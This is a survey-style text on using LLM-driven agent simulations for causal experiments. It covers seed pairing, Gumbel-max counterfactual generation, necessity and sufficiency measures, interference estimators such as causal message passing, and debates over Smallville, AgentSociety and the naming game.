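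Researchers can also overcount by treating every run as independent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions converge in groups, has 468 runs but only three seeds. Each seed fixes the agents' dispositions, their initial opinions and two of the networks, so many runs share a population. The paper therefore presents its tests only as evidence of consistency across the combinations it tried.

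### What a shared seed holds fixed

Pairing runs by seed helps only to the extent that their outcomes are correlated, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) also finds. A shared seed often produces less correlation than researchers expect.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* why two runs with the same seed can still differ by chance. The software takes the next number in the seed's sequence whenever something random has to happen. In the control run of their example, the first number determines that a simulated person catches a disease, the second sets the incubation time, and the third determines whether a second person falls ill. In the treatment run, a vaccine protects the first person, who then needs no incubation time. The second number now determines whether the second person falls ill, so that person may be ill in one run and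 healthy in the other, although the vaccine did not change their risk. Similarly, if one user on a simulated platform does not write a reply, the random login times of everyone after that user could change.

The average over many independent seeds is still correct, but it is less precise because the paired runs become less alike. Claims about individuals also become less reliable. If Ben posts an insult in one run and not in the other, the cause may be the feed or a shifted sequence of random numbers.

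Buffalo and colleagues solve this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "Ben, login, day 4", so that other events don't affect it. They argue that software cannot decide what counts as the same event in both runs, so a person has to. For example, if Ben sees Carl's post where he would have seen Ana's, the random number that determines whether he replies could be tied to that place in the feed or to the post's author. They also describe a simple check: add a treatment that uses up random numbers but changes nothing else. If the outcomes differ from those of the control run, the pairing is faulty.

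Even then, the language model's own choices are not matched, as *Gradient Estimation for LLM-Embedded Simulation Optimization* (2026) points out. The model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one partly at random.

The Gumbel-max trick makes this randomness reusable. The software adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Every token keeps the same probability as in ordinary sampling, but all the randomness now comes from a list of numbers that a researcher can save. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which applies the trick to student writing, records these numbers, changes the prompt and regenerates the text with the same numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that only a token that has become more likely relative to the original can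 replace it. If nobody saved the numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a way to sample a set that could have produced the existing text.

This would let an experimenter use the same random numbers for Ben under both feeds, but it requires the scores for all tokens, which usually means running an open model oneself. The match also weakens once the two texts diverge, because the same numbers then apply to a different sentence in each run.

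*Gradient Estimation* instead matches whole actions. Suppose a simulated user replies to a post with probability 0.30 in the control run and 0.25 in the treatment run. If the software draws the two decisions independently, they differ 40% of the time. The paper's method, maximal coupling, reduces this to 5%, the minimum these probabilities allow. The researcher needs the probability of each action but no other access to the model. The method therefore suits likes and follows better than posts, which have no short list of options. The paper tests the method in a simulation of people learning new software, so the gain on a busy social platform has yet to be measured.

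### Necessity and sufficiency

A moderator cannot learn from an average effect whether a particular comment caused a particular quarrel. Goyal and colleagues therefore borrow two quantities from climate science, where researchers use them to judge whether a factor caused an extreme weather event. Let X = 1 if the suspected cause is present and Y = 1 if the harmful outcome occurs. Y₀ is the outcome that would occur without the cause, and Y₁ is the outcome that would occur with it.

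The probability of necessity, P(Y₀ = 0 | Y = 1, X = 1), is the share of cases with both the cause and the outcome that would not have had the outcome without the cause. The probability of sufficiency, P(Y₁ = 1 | Y = 0, X = 0), is the share of cases with neither that would have had the outcome if the cause had been present.

Neither can be read directly from outcome rates, because each depends on what would have happened to the same case under the other condition. Two assumptions solve this. Exogeneity means that nothing which affects the outcome also influences who gets the cause. An experimenter who sets the treatment satisfies it by design, although random assignment does not prevent user drift, in which the treatment text itself changes who the simulated user implicitly is. Monotonicity means that the cause never works in opposite directions in different cases. If p₁ and p₀ are the outcome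 rates with and without the cause, then

necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁

sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

Goyal and colleagues invent a study of a counter-speech bot, which answers the first uncivil message in a thread. The suspected cause of severe harassment is the bot's absence. Of 1,000 simulated threads, 30% escalate to severe harassment without the bot and 8% with it, which gives a necessity of 0.73 and a sufficiency of 0.24. Sorting the threads into four types shows where these numbers come from and what happens if the bot sometimes backfires.

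| Type of thread | Bot never backfires | Bot backfires in 50 threads |
|---|---|---|
| Escalates with or without the bot | 80 | 30 |
| Escalates only without the bot | 220 | 270 |
| Escalates only with the bot | 0 | 50 |
| Stays calm either way | 700 | 650 |
| Necessity | 220/300 = 0.73 | 270/300 = 0.90 |
| Sufficiency | 220/920 = 0.24 | 270/920 = 0.29 |

If the bot never backfires, 73% of the threads that escalated without it would have stayed calm with it, and 24% of the threads that stayed calm with it would have escalated without it. If it does backfire, the formulas give lower bounds, and the true values are higher. We can't tell from the escalation rates whether it backfires, because both columns have the same rates, 30% without the bot and 8% with it. Goyal and colleagues consider backfiring realistic, since some users may find a bot's reply patronising.

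They recommend necessity to moderators reviewing an incident and sufficiency to designers asking whether a measure will work reliably. The second recommendation is doubtful in this example. A perfect bot that prevented every escalation would have a sufficiency of only 0.30, because 700 threads would have stayed calm without it. A designer probably cares more about the share of otherwise escalating threads that the bot keeps calm, which is 0.73. The names also depend on how the cause and outcome are coded. If the cause is the presence of the bot and the outcome is a calm thread, 0.73 becomes the sufficiency and 0.24 the necessity.

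An unrealistic simulator can also affect the two numbers differently. Suppose real threads escalate a tenth as often as simulated ones, at 3% without the bot and 0.8% with it. Necessity stays at 0.73 because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates, but sufficiency falls to 0.02. Goyal and colleagues would call a simulator adequate if both rates are close to the real ones.

They also suggest looking for backfiring by comparing the effect across individual threads. This requires using the same random numbers in a thread's runs with and without the bot. Suppose every thread has a 30% risk of escalating without the bot and an 8% risk with it, so the bot never raises the risk. If the two runs use independent random numbers, 5.6% of threads (0.70 × 0.08) will stay calm without the bot and escalate with it, which looks exactly like backfiring. With shared random numbers, these cases disappear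 and the threads fall into the first column of the table. The alternative is to run each thread many times under both conditions and compare its two escalation rates.

### Testing why an effect occurs

Manning, Zhu and Horton automated the whole process of designing and analysing such experiments in *Automated Social Science* (2024), before most of this work appeared. They used structural causal models, in which a set of equations computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the other equations and the noise unchanged, which is why Buffalo and colleagues insist that paired runs share their noise.

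Manning and colleagues also used the equations as a plan for the experiment. Given only the phrase "two people bargaining over a mug", GPT-4 proposed an outcome (whether they make a deal) and three possible causes: the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum price and the seller's attachment to the mug. These choices determined which attributes to vary across the simulated people, what to ask them afterwards and which regression to fit. All three causes affected whether the simulated people made a deal. In a simulated bail hearing, a remorseful defendant received lower bail, while the number of cases the judge had already heard made no difference. In a simulated auction, the final price was always close to the second-highest amount that any bidder was willing to pay, as auction theory predicts.

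Because these results are unsurprising, Manning and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could have predicted them without a simulation. It usually got the direction of an effect right, but its estimates were on average 13.2 times as large as the simulated effects. The simulation therefore produced information that asking the model directly did not. In three of the four experiments, however, the predictions were judged against the simulation itself, so the comparison does not show that simulated effects are closer to human ones than GPT-4's predictions are. In the fourth, an auction, both could be compared with auction theory, and the simulation came much closer to it than the direct predictions did.

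*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RePair, a method for studying how individual behaviour adds up to a collective result. Its experiments estimate how much a cause matters. The researchers first build a simulated world and adjust it until the relevant behaviour is possible, before testing any explanation. They then write a proposed mechanism as one sentence, such as "You tend to do what the people around you were doing", and record in advance which way it should move the outcome. Next they add the sentence to every agent's profile and compare the result with a run that uses an otherwise identical setup without it. Finally, they check the logs to see whether the agents behaved as the explanation requires.

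The first step matters, as a simulation of residential segregation shows. When households could take any number of actions per turn, they spent their time chatting, and a household decided to move in only one of six runs. With a limit of one action per turn, decisions to move appeared in all six runs. A rule about neighbours could not have had much effect in the first version, because households so rarely decided to move.

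Liu and colleagues tested 23 rules in four simulated worlds, covering segregation, contributions to a shared fund, group discussion and the spread of cooperation. For 12 rules, the 90% interval of the effect was entirely on the predicted side of zero. If none of the rules worked, about one of the 23 would meet this standard by chance.

Some of these successes show little more than that the model follows instructions. In the world with a shared fund, the sentence "You take the option that leaves you the most credits" cut the share of decisions to contribute by 78.6 percentage points, but that sentence itself describes keeping the credits. Other rules may have worked through history the model had learned. In the segregation world, one sentence made every family unwilling to live where most neighbours were "not your own kind". Only 30% of the residents were Black at the start, so the rule, taken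 literally, gave Black families more reason to leave. But the departure rate rose from 5.8% to 11.2% per period for white households, and only from 3.4% to 5.2% for Black households. The model may have been reproducing what it had learned about white flight from American cities.

### Wordings, models and the order of events

The shared-fund world provides the best evidence on how much such results depend on details. Four players each receive 20 credits per period and decide how many to contribute to the fund. Every contributed credit pays 0.4 credits to each player, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. Players can also pay to punish one another. Liu and colleagues ran this game in 268 configurations, each combining one of four language models with particular prompt wordings.

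One rule, a dislike of ending up with less than the others, had 26 wordings meant to be equivalent. Half of them moved contributions in the opposite direction from the prediction. Their effects averaged close to zero but ranged from −1.18 to +0.76 standard deviations of the baseline. A researcher who had run one wording a hundred times would have had a precise estimate of only that wording's effect. Shirani and Bayati's experiment used one wording for each banner, so its 25 runs cannot show whether a differently worded appeal to vote would have worked as well.

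A rule about contributing as much as one expects from others raised the share of decisions to contribute by 12.0 percentage points when placed at the end of the profile, but by only about 4 when placed near the beginning. The strongest rule was the same for all four models, but conclusions about the other rules varied by model. Random samples of eight configurations always identified the strongest rule, but even with samples of 40, the conclusions about all five rules matched the full results only 80% of the time.

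In the world about the spread of cooperation, sixteen players sat at four tables for five periods, and no two players met twice. Between periods they saw what the others at their table had contributed. The sentence about doing what the people around you were doing raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits, from a baseline of 5.93. Most of this effect seems to be a direct response to the sentence, rather than generosity spreading from player to player. The logs show that players given the sentence already contributed 7.3 credits in the first period, compared with 5.7 in the baseline, before they had seen anyone else's contribution. Generosity may still have spread later, and Liu and colleagues propose to test this by varying what the players can see.

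Another rule, a sentence about being willing to spend credits to make a point, failed at a later step. It added 15.6 acts of punishment per run, but players then contributed slightly less often. In the human experiment that this simulated world imitates, the chance to punish kept contributions high.

### The dispute before language models

Social scientists had argued for years about whether agent-based models can support causal claims. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* suggests that simulation may bypass the fundamental problem of causal inference, because the same agents go through both conditions. This is true for the artificial population, as long as both conditions use the same random draws. Sceptics objected that the models consist entirely of assumptions and so reveal nothing about the real world.

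Manzo and Sage (2024), in *Perspectives on Causality*, answer that experiments on people also rest on assumptions, some of which data cannot test, such as the absence of interference. They add that the objection fits abstract models like Schelling's better than models built from data. In an early example of the second kind, Torsten Hägerstrand simulated how new farming methods spread in Sweden, taking his rules from observation and comparing his results with the actual spread. Casini and Manzo (2016), in *Agent-based Models and Causality*, had already argued that simulations provide evidence about causes only under specific conditions, and that researchers should combine them with methods based on data. These arguments answer the sceptics only in part, because a simulator's assumptions produce the outcome itself, while a false assumption in an experiment on people distorts a measurement of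 something real.

In *A Comparison of Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula for Causal Inference*, Hernán, Freedberg and colleagues (2017) created artificial populations in which they knew the true effect of a treatment on deaths. The populations differed in how common an unknown cause of death was, but the same causes led to the same consequences in all of them. An agent-based model gave correct answers when all its inputs came from the population of interest. When any input came from another population, the model misjudged the death rate and often found an effect where there was none. A language model learned from the writing of people in many places and years, so a researcher who builds a simulator on one can hardly claim that all the simulator's inputs come from the platform's own users.

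Part of the dispute was about what a cause is. Manzo and Sage distinguish dependence, where the outcome would have been different without the cause, from production, where the cause starts a process that leads to the outcome. Randomised experiments are designed to detect dependence, while agent-based models can represent a process step by step. But a process that could produce a pattern is only a candidate explanation, as Xue and colleagues put it. This was already a problem with Schelling's grid, and it applies to language models too. In Liu and colleagues' segregation world, four different rules all widened the gap between white and Black departure rates, though the timing of departures sometimes distinguished them. Families that expected their neighbours to leave moved out in period 7.1 on average, compared with 10.6 in the baseline, so dated records of real moves could help to test that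 explanation.

*Emulating Target Trials to Improve Causal Inference From Agent-Based Models* (Murray, Marshall and Buchanan, 2021) offers a practical rule for cases where people affect one another. Before building the model, the researcher writes down the trial on real people it is meant to stand in for, including who takes part, what they receive and how the outcome is measured. Doing this for the voting experiment would have revealed the differences in message, exposure time and measurement before the first run.

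## Can simulators test the statistical methods used in real platform experiments?

A company testing a new feed wants to know what would happen if everyone had it, but its experiment covers only some users, and they influence one another. Statisticians have proposed many estimators (rules for calculating an effect from data) for this situation. Researchers can use a simulator to see which estimator comes closest to the true effect, which they find by comparing runs with everyone treated and with no one treated. That effect only has to hold for the simulated users, so the simulator doesn't need to be as realistic as it would for forecasting.

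### How an ordinary comparison misses most of an effect

Suppose users write 10 comments a week on average, and a new feed adds 2 for anyone who has it. Users also write more when their contacts have it, by 4 comments times the share of their contacts who are treated. Under random assignment, treated and untreated users have the same share of treated contacts on average.

| Share of users treated | Treated users | Untreated users | All users |
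|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 12.8 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| 50% | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| 80% | 15.2 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| 100% | 16 | – | 16 |

With half the users treated, treated users write 2 more comments than untreated users, but the true difference between treating everyone and treating no one is 6. The spillover raises both groups equally, so the comparison misses it, and neither a larger experiment nor a different treated share would fix this. The error can even reverse the conclusion. If the spillover were −4 instead of +4, perhaps because treated users' comments crowded out everyone else's, the comparison would still give +2, but giving everyone the feed would lower the average by 2.

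In the last column, the average for all users rises by 3.6 as the treated share goes from 20% to 80%. At that rate, it would rise by 6 as the share goes from 0% to 100%. This suggests that experimenters can get around the problem by extending the treatment in stages, which lets them estimate the total effect without knowing who is connected to whom.

### Causal message passing

The method in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* develops this idea for effects that take time to spread. In its simplest form, it describes the whole population with one equation:

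νₜ₊₁ = δ + θνₜ + τpₜ₊₁ + λνₜpₜ₊₁

Here νₜ is the average outcome in period t, and pₜ is the share of users treated. The researcher estimates the four constants by regression on the periods of the experiment. The researcher then runs the equation forward twice from the average before treatment, once with p = 1 in every period and once with p = 0, and takes the difference. In the example above, δ is 10, τ is 6 and the other two constants are zero, so the two paths end at 16 and 10.

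This works only if the rule linking each period to the next stays the same. Suppose comments also rise by 1 from each stage to the next for an unrelated reason, such as an approaching election. The averages at 20%, 50% and 80% are then 11.2, 14 and 16.8, and the simple calculation gives a total effect of 9.3 instead of 6.

An experiment also has few periods from which to learn the equation. Shirani, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?*, get more data by dividing users into many overlapping batches. Some batches contain more users who were treated early, so each batch gives a different path of treatment and outcome. To select the form of the equation and the batch size, the researchers leave out one stage of the rollout, fit each candidate on the other stages, and choose the one that best predicts the omitted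 stage. This method, which they call counterfactual cross-validation, needs no simulator, so a company can use it on a real experiment.

However, cross-validation can check predictions only for the treated shares that occurred. In most of the tests, the rollout stopped at 60%, so any prediction from there to 100% is extrapolation. If the spillover in the example appeared only when at least nine in ten of a user's contacts were treated, almost nobody would experience it during the rollout. The method would then estimate a total effect near 2, and cross-validation would not detect the error.

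### Tests in six artificial settings

Shirani and colleagues compared causal message passing with two standard estimators, the difference between treated and untreated averages and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each user's outcome by the inverse of their chance of being in the condition they were in. In the worked example, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator would also give 2 on average.

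One of their six settings is a social network of 1,000 users simulated by GPT-3.5. Untreated users see posts in random order, and treated users see posts ranked by how much their friends engaged with them. The outcome is the number of likes and replies per user. The share of users treated rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over 30 periods. Generating the experiment and its true answer took about 100,000 calls to the model, and the researchers managed 10 runs, compared with 100 for each of the other settings.

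Those other settings use ordinary equations and rules, often with real data. They cover opinions spreading through three regional networks from a real social media site, an auction, taxi routes in New York, messages encouraging exercise, and servers sharing work in a data centre, where speeding up some servers changes how many tasks the others receive.

Causal message passing had smaller bias and less variation than both alternatives in the social network, the opinion networks, the auction and the taxi setting. In the opinion networks, the auction and the data centre, the standard estimators did not reliably show whether the effect was positive or negative. These hardest cases did not include the language-model network.

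Some of these successes demonstrate more than others. The taxi simulation computes each route's traffic by adding a baseline, the traffic on neighbouring routes and the treatments. That is close to the equation the method fits, so success there mainly confirms that the procedure works when its assumptions nearly hold. *Linear models for causal inference under network interference* (2026) reports a typical test of this kind, which generates outcomes from a linear equation on random networks and finds that linear estimators that account for interference are unbiased. A language model has the advantage that no one writes an equation for its behaviour, though Shirani and colleagues' prompt does tell users to consider their friends' engagement, among other things.

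A simulator can also expose a method's failures. In *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) applied causal message passing to data from LLM-SocioPol, where the ordinary comparison had underestimated the social message's effect. They grouped the 40 days before the election into four rounds, one without treatment and one for each stage of the rollout. Voting intentions rose strongly even without treatment. For the weak informational message, the method attributed part of this rise to the treatment and so overestimated the effect, as in the example with the trend. Its estimate was more accurate for the stronger social message.

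### Populations that mix people and bots

Some companies want to measure how a change to their platform affects people but cannot tell which accounts are run by AI. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) built a test for this case in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*. They simulated a dating forum with 100 people and 100 bots posing as people, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The treatment replaced one of the four discussion threads in a user's feed with a couple's success story. Starting each run from the same warmed-up forum, they treated no one in the first, everyone in the second, and a share that rose from 20% to 80% in the third, which served as the experiment.

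When everyone was treated, the simulated people engaged with 0.505 more threads per round and the bots with 0.418 fewer, and the average effect over all accounts was only +0.043. The new estimator has to recover the effect on people from the experiment, given only a score for each account's probability of being human. It forms groups with different average scores and treatment histories, fits a version of the causal message passing equation to them, and projects the result to a group of only people.

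| Estimator | Estimated effect on people (true value 0.505) |
|---|---|
| New estimator, least accurate scores | 0.605 |
| New estimator, intermediate scores | 0.475 |
| New estimator, most accurate scores | 0.389 |
| Causal message passing | 0.022 |
| Treated minus untreated, all accounts | −0.022 |
| Treated minus untreated, probable humans only | −0.028 |

The opposite reactions come from the prompts. The people's prompt describes them as more motivated after something like a success story, while the bots' prompt says positive posts "feel naive" to them. This would be a serious flaw in a study of how bots behave, but it is acceptable in a test of an estimator, which needs only a known answer. Standard causal message passing did better than the table suggests, because it estimates the average over all accounts and came close to 0.043.

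Oddly, the most accurate scores did not give the most accurate estimate. Overman and colleagues suggest that noisier scores help by making the groups more varied. Another likely reason is that the scores are not true probabilities. With the least accurate scores, people score about 0.7 and bots about 0.3, plus noise, so an account that scores 0.7 is human about 97% of the time. The estimator counts a group of such accounts as 70% human and extrapolates too far to reach 100%. This error shrinks as the scores improve, which fits the steady fall in the estimate from 0.605 to 0.389. If so, the moderately accurate scores gave a good estimate partly because two errors cancelled out.

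The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the estimator's equation. At most about 8% of accounts were misclassified as human or bot, so opposite reactions cannot have cancelled out among the probable humans. Yet those who saw the story in a given round were no more active than those who did not. The effect must also have reached untreated people, either through other users' replies or because each prompt repeats the user's mood from the previous round. In the equation, however, spillover is the same for people and bots, and only their baseline and direct response can differ. The estimator was fairly accurate on a forum that seems to violate its assumptions. A test with different prompts would show whether that was luck.

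### An earlier use: verdicts on rewritten posts

Researchers had already used language models to test a different kind of estimator against known answers. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, wanted to estimate how changing a text affects readers when nobody has read the changed version. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each post to sound angrier, and also rephrased it at its original level of anger. A language model then judged both versions, which gave the researchers both potential outcomes for every post. They hid the verdicts on the angrier versions and tested how well each estimator recovered the average effect.

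The paper's own method predicts the missing verdicts with a classifier trained to ignore general differences between rewritten and original posts. Its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary classifier, but the errors varied so much over five repetitions that this ranking is uncertain. Inverse propensity weighting clearly failed. Its error was 154.61, although an effect on a yes-or-no verdict cannot be larger than 1. The method divides by the estimated probability that a text belongs to its group, and some of these probabilities were close to zero because angry posts are easy to recognise.

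Guo and colleagues note that the effects come from a simulated judge, and that verdicts from a single model may be correlated. Each verdict came from a separate model call, so the test contains no spillover between readers and cannot show how these estimators would perform on a platform where readers see one another's verdicts.

### What the simulated interference has to get right

An estimator that works in a simulator can be expected to work on a real platform only if the simulator includes the conditions that could make it fail there. For causal message passing, these conditions include strong trends over time and spillovers that start only once many users are treated, which Shirani and Bayati list as limits of the method. The original method's mathematical results also assume that very many others each influence a user slightly. A few accounts with huge followings break this assumption,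 and Shirani and Bayati propose tracking the treatment of such accounts individually.

LLM-SocioPol is also a mild test of an estimator, because its spillover was much weaker relative to the direct effect than Facebook's. The ordinary comparison recovered about 70% of the total effect in LLM-SocioPol, but it recovers only a third when the spillover is twice the direct effect, as in the worked example.

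Researchers may also tune an estimator to the simulator, since they can see the true effect and keep adjusting the method until its estimate matches. The risk is greater here because Shirani and Bayati helped to create the estimator, the six test settings, LLM-SocioPol and the dating forum. Cross-validation limits the tuning because it selects a model using only the experiment's data, but Shirani and colleagues also narrowed the candidate models to suit each setting. They have published the settings, so other teams can run rival methods on them. A harder test would use a simulator built by someone else and keep the true effect secret until the estimate is submitted.

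Real experiments provide a check that no one can tune in this way. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants, such as drivers in a ride-sharing service. It compared causal message passing with a method that uses records of who interacted with whom. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect for all three outcome measures in both experiments, while an analysis that ignored interference gave the opposite direction in four of the six cases. In the larger experiment, both methods found that the treatment significantly worsened the measure used to decide on a launch, whereas the analysis that ignored interference had estimated a statistically insignificant improvement.

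Economic theory also predicted that ignoring spillovers would inflate one of the measures, and it did in both experiments. However, the two methods differed on statistical significance in three of the six cases. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method gives the true effect, so both could be wrong in the same direction. For confidentiality, they report only the direction and significance of each effect, so an estimate of 3 from one method and 6 from the other would count as agreement.

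## How does this differ from watching a simulated society?

In many of the best-known simulations built on language models, researchers set up an artificial society, let it run, and describe what happens, without comparing two conditions. The simulated town that revived agent-based modelling in 2023 was mostly a study of this kind. Later studies took from it a standard design for simulated users and a popular but weak way of judging them.

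### A town of 25 agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town that resembles the video game *The Sims*, with houses, shops, a cafe and a college. GPT-3.5 played all 25 inhabitants. Each started with a one-paragraph description of their job and relationships, and the town ran for two simulated days.

The main technical problem was memory. The software logged everything an agent did or noticed as a sentence in plain English, and the log soon became too long for a prompt. So the software scored every memory and passed only the highest-scoring ones to the model:

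score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Recency decays by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the agent last used the memory. The model rates importance when the memory forms, giving 2 out of 10 to tidying a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how closely the memory's meaning matches the current situation.

Two or three times a day, the software also prompted the model for questions that an agent's last 100 memories could answer, and stored the answers as new memories. Park and colleagues call this reflection. Without reflection, a student named Klaus said he would like to spend an hour with a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew, but with it he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. The model also planned each agent's day in five to eight parts, divided these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revised the plan in response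 to events.

Park and colleagues judged the agents by believability, or how lifelike their behaviour looks to people. They interviewed the agents at the end of the two days, and 100 people ranked five sets of answers to the same questions. The full design scored 29.9. Removing reflection lowered the score to 26.9, removing planning as well lowered it to 25.6, and removing all memory lowered it to 21.2. The fifth set came from paid online workers who had watched a replay of the agent's life and answered in its voice. Their answers scored 23.0, which was not significantly different from the score of the version without memory.

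The workers were a modest baseline, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, but a standard by which people rank fourth out of five cannot measure how closely behavior matches what people do. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a critical review by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), cites a similar result. When judges had to decide which of two conversation partners was human, they chose GPT-4.5 over the actual person 73% of the time.

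The town's most famous result began when Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the cafe where she worked. After two days, 12 other agents had heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the seven who didn't, three had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. News of another agent's run for mayor spread from one agent to eight. The number of pairs who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222 out of a possible 300.

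### From a town to a city

AgentSociety, a simulator from 2025, has more than 10,000 agents, who travel around a city, work, spend money and talk to one another. Its builders generated about five million interactions and used the simulator to study polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and a hurricane. Polarisation can develop without any intervention, so a researcher can study it by watching. The researcher has to introduce a basic income or a hurricane, and comparing that run with a matched run without the change makes the study an experiment.

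Watching and experimenting differ in more than the number of conditions:

| | Watching a simulated society | Experimenting on one |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What happens when these agents interact? | What difference does this change make? |
| What is varied | Often nothing after the start | One factor, with the rest held fixed |
| Unit of analysis | Often agents or events within one run | The run |
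| Standard of success | The behaviour looks lifelike or resembles a known pattern | The difference is larger than chance variation between runs |
| Claim licensed | Such agents can produce this pattern | The change causes this effect in this simulator |

In Smallville, news of Isabella's party may have spread because she started with the intention to invite people, because many agents ate at her cafe, or because GPT-3.5 tends to go along with what others propose. Park and colleagues noticed that Isabella rarely refused a suggestion, even when other agents proposed a Shakespeare reading or a networking event for her party. A single run cannot separate these explanations. A researcher would have to run the town many times, move Isabella's job to a quieter building in half of the runs, and compare how far the news travelled.

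Park and colleagues compared conditions in the interviews but avoided rerunning the town. All versions of an agent answered from memories collected under the full design, because separate runs would have drifted into different states and made the answers hard to compare. This was sensible for a study of interview answers, but in an experiment on a society the drift is part of the outcome.

The same software can be used both to watch a simulated society and to experiment on it. *CAMO* (2026), a system that searches for the causes of collective patterns, intervenes in both Smallville and AgentSociety. In Smallville it edits memories, public information or the agents' opportunities to meet, and examines how well they coordinate. Its answers in these tests are compared with causes that people identified by hand, so agreement depends partly on how well those people understood the simulator. *When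 Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) simulates a population reacting to a mortgage crisis, which could also be left to run, and varies the share of extremist agents from zero to about 10%. RePair, described earlier, instead adds a proposed cause to every agent's profile.

### How models settle on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) combines watching and experimenting. In it, 24 agents running on the same model play a naming game. In each turn, two agents chosen at random each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five games and mentions a single partner, so the agent has no information about the rest of the population.

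Each population settled on a single letter, whichever of the four models it was built on. Populations built on three of the models did so within 15 rounds, while those built on the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters. By repeating the game up to 40 times per model, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that some letters won far more often than others and that the favourites differed between models.

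To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third game it chose M 56.3% of the time, and most populations went on to adopt M. The researchers call this a collective bias that emerges among individually unbiased agents.

Their own figures suggest a more ordinary explanation. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Each agent therefore favours M, but only once it has a history of mixed results. The interaction supplies those histories and amplifies the preference. A test of single agents could detect the preference in advance if it included such histories as well as an empty memory.

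Once a population had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues experimented on it by adding agents that always played the other letter and varying how many there were. Experiments on people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2%, about one agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had agreed on.

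### Did the models already know the answer?

A language model may reproduce a social pattern because it has read about the pattern, a problem known as data leakage. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection to the naming game. They described the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the game resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how play would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that players should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

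Barrie and Törnberg conclude that two explanations fit the results equally well. The agents may have worked out a convention, or they may have behaved like the players described in the published literature. Disguising the game with odd symbols would probably not help researchers tell which is right, because the agents could still recognise its structure. A completely new game would help, but there would be no human results for comparison.

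They also object that part of the agreement is built into the software. When two agents match, it cuts each agent's list of candidate words down to the matching one, which makes later matches on that word more likely.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and works only within a pair. Different pairs match on different words, so the rule alone doesn't explain why a whole population agrees. They also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a population, and every model said one opponent in all five attempts. The "convergence" the models had predicted was therefore between two players. If agents locked in their first successful letter, as GPT-4.1 recommended when asked, the population would stay divided.

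A slightly more flexible strategy would not produce agreement either. Suppose agents repeat their letter after a match and adopt their partner's letter after a mismatch, which is nearly what Llama 3.1 did in its second game. With two letters, a mismatched pair would swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter would never change. To reach agreement, agents have to depart from this rule as they respond to a longer history.

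Other evidence also suggests that the models were not just repeating the literature. They abandoned established conventions because of a few stubborn agents, which they would not have done if they were reproducing a known result. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned a convention with no stubborn agents present. The thresholds for overturning a convention, 2% and 67%, are also far from the 25% found in published experiments on people, and a memorised result should have been closer to that figure.

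This answers the strong version of the objection, that the models reproduced an outcome already in their training data. It doesn't answer a weaker version, that the models' individual moves may still come from that data. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this but see no problem, since the original study did not treat its agents as stand-ins for people. It matters a great deal for a study that does. In their own informal tests of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other can refuse, most models' responses described their choices as based on existing research. Knowing the research can affect people in a similar way. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that game theory predicts.

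### How researchers check their simulations

Most early studies did intend their agents to represent people. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 of them, published up to March 2025, all with interacting agents. In 22, the main validation was entirely subjective, such as an argument that the behaviour resembled a familiar social pattern, or ratings by the researchers, paid workers or another language model. Fifteen of those 22 had no other validation. The remaining 13 studies relied mainly on firmer evidence, usually data from people.

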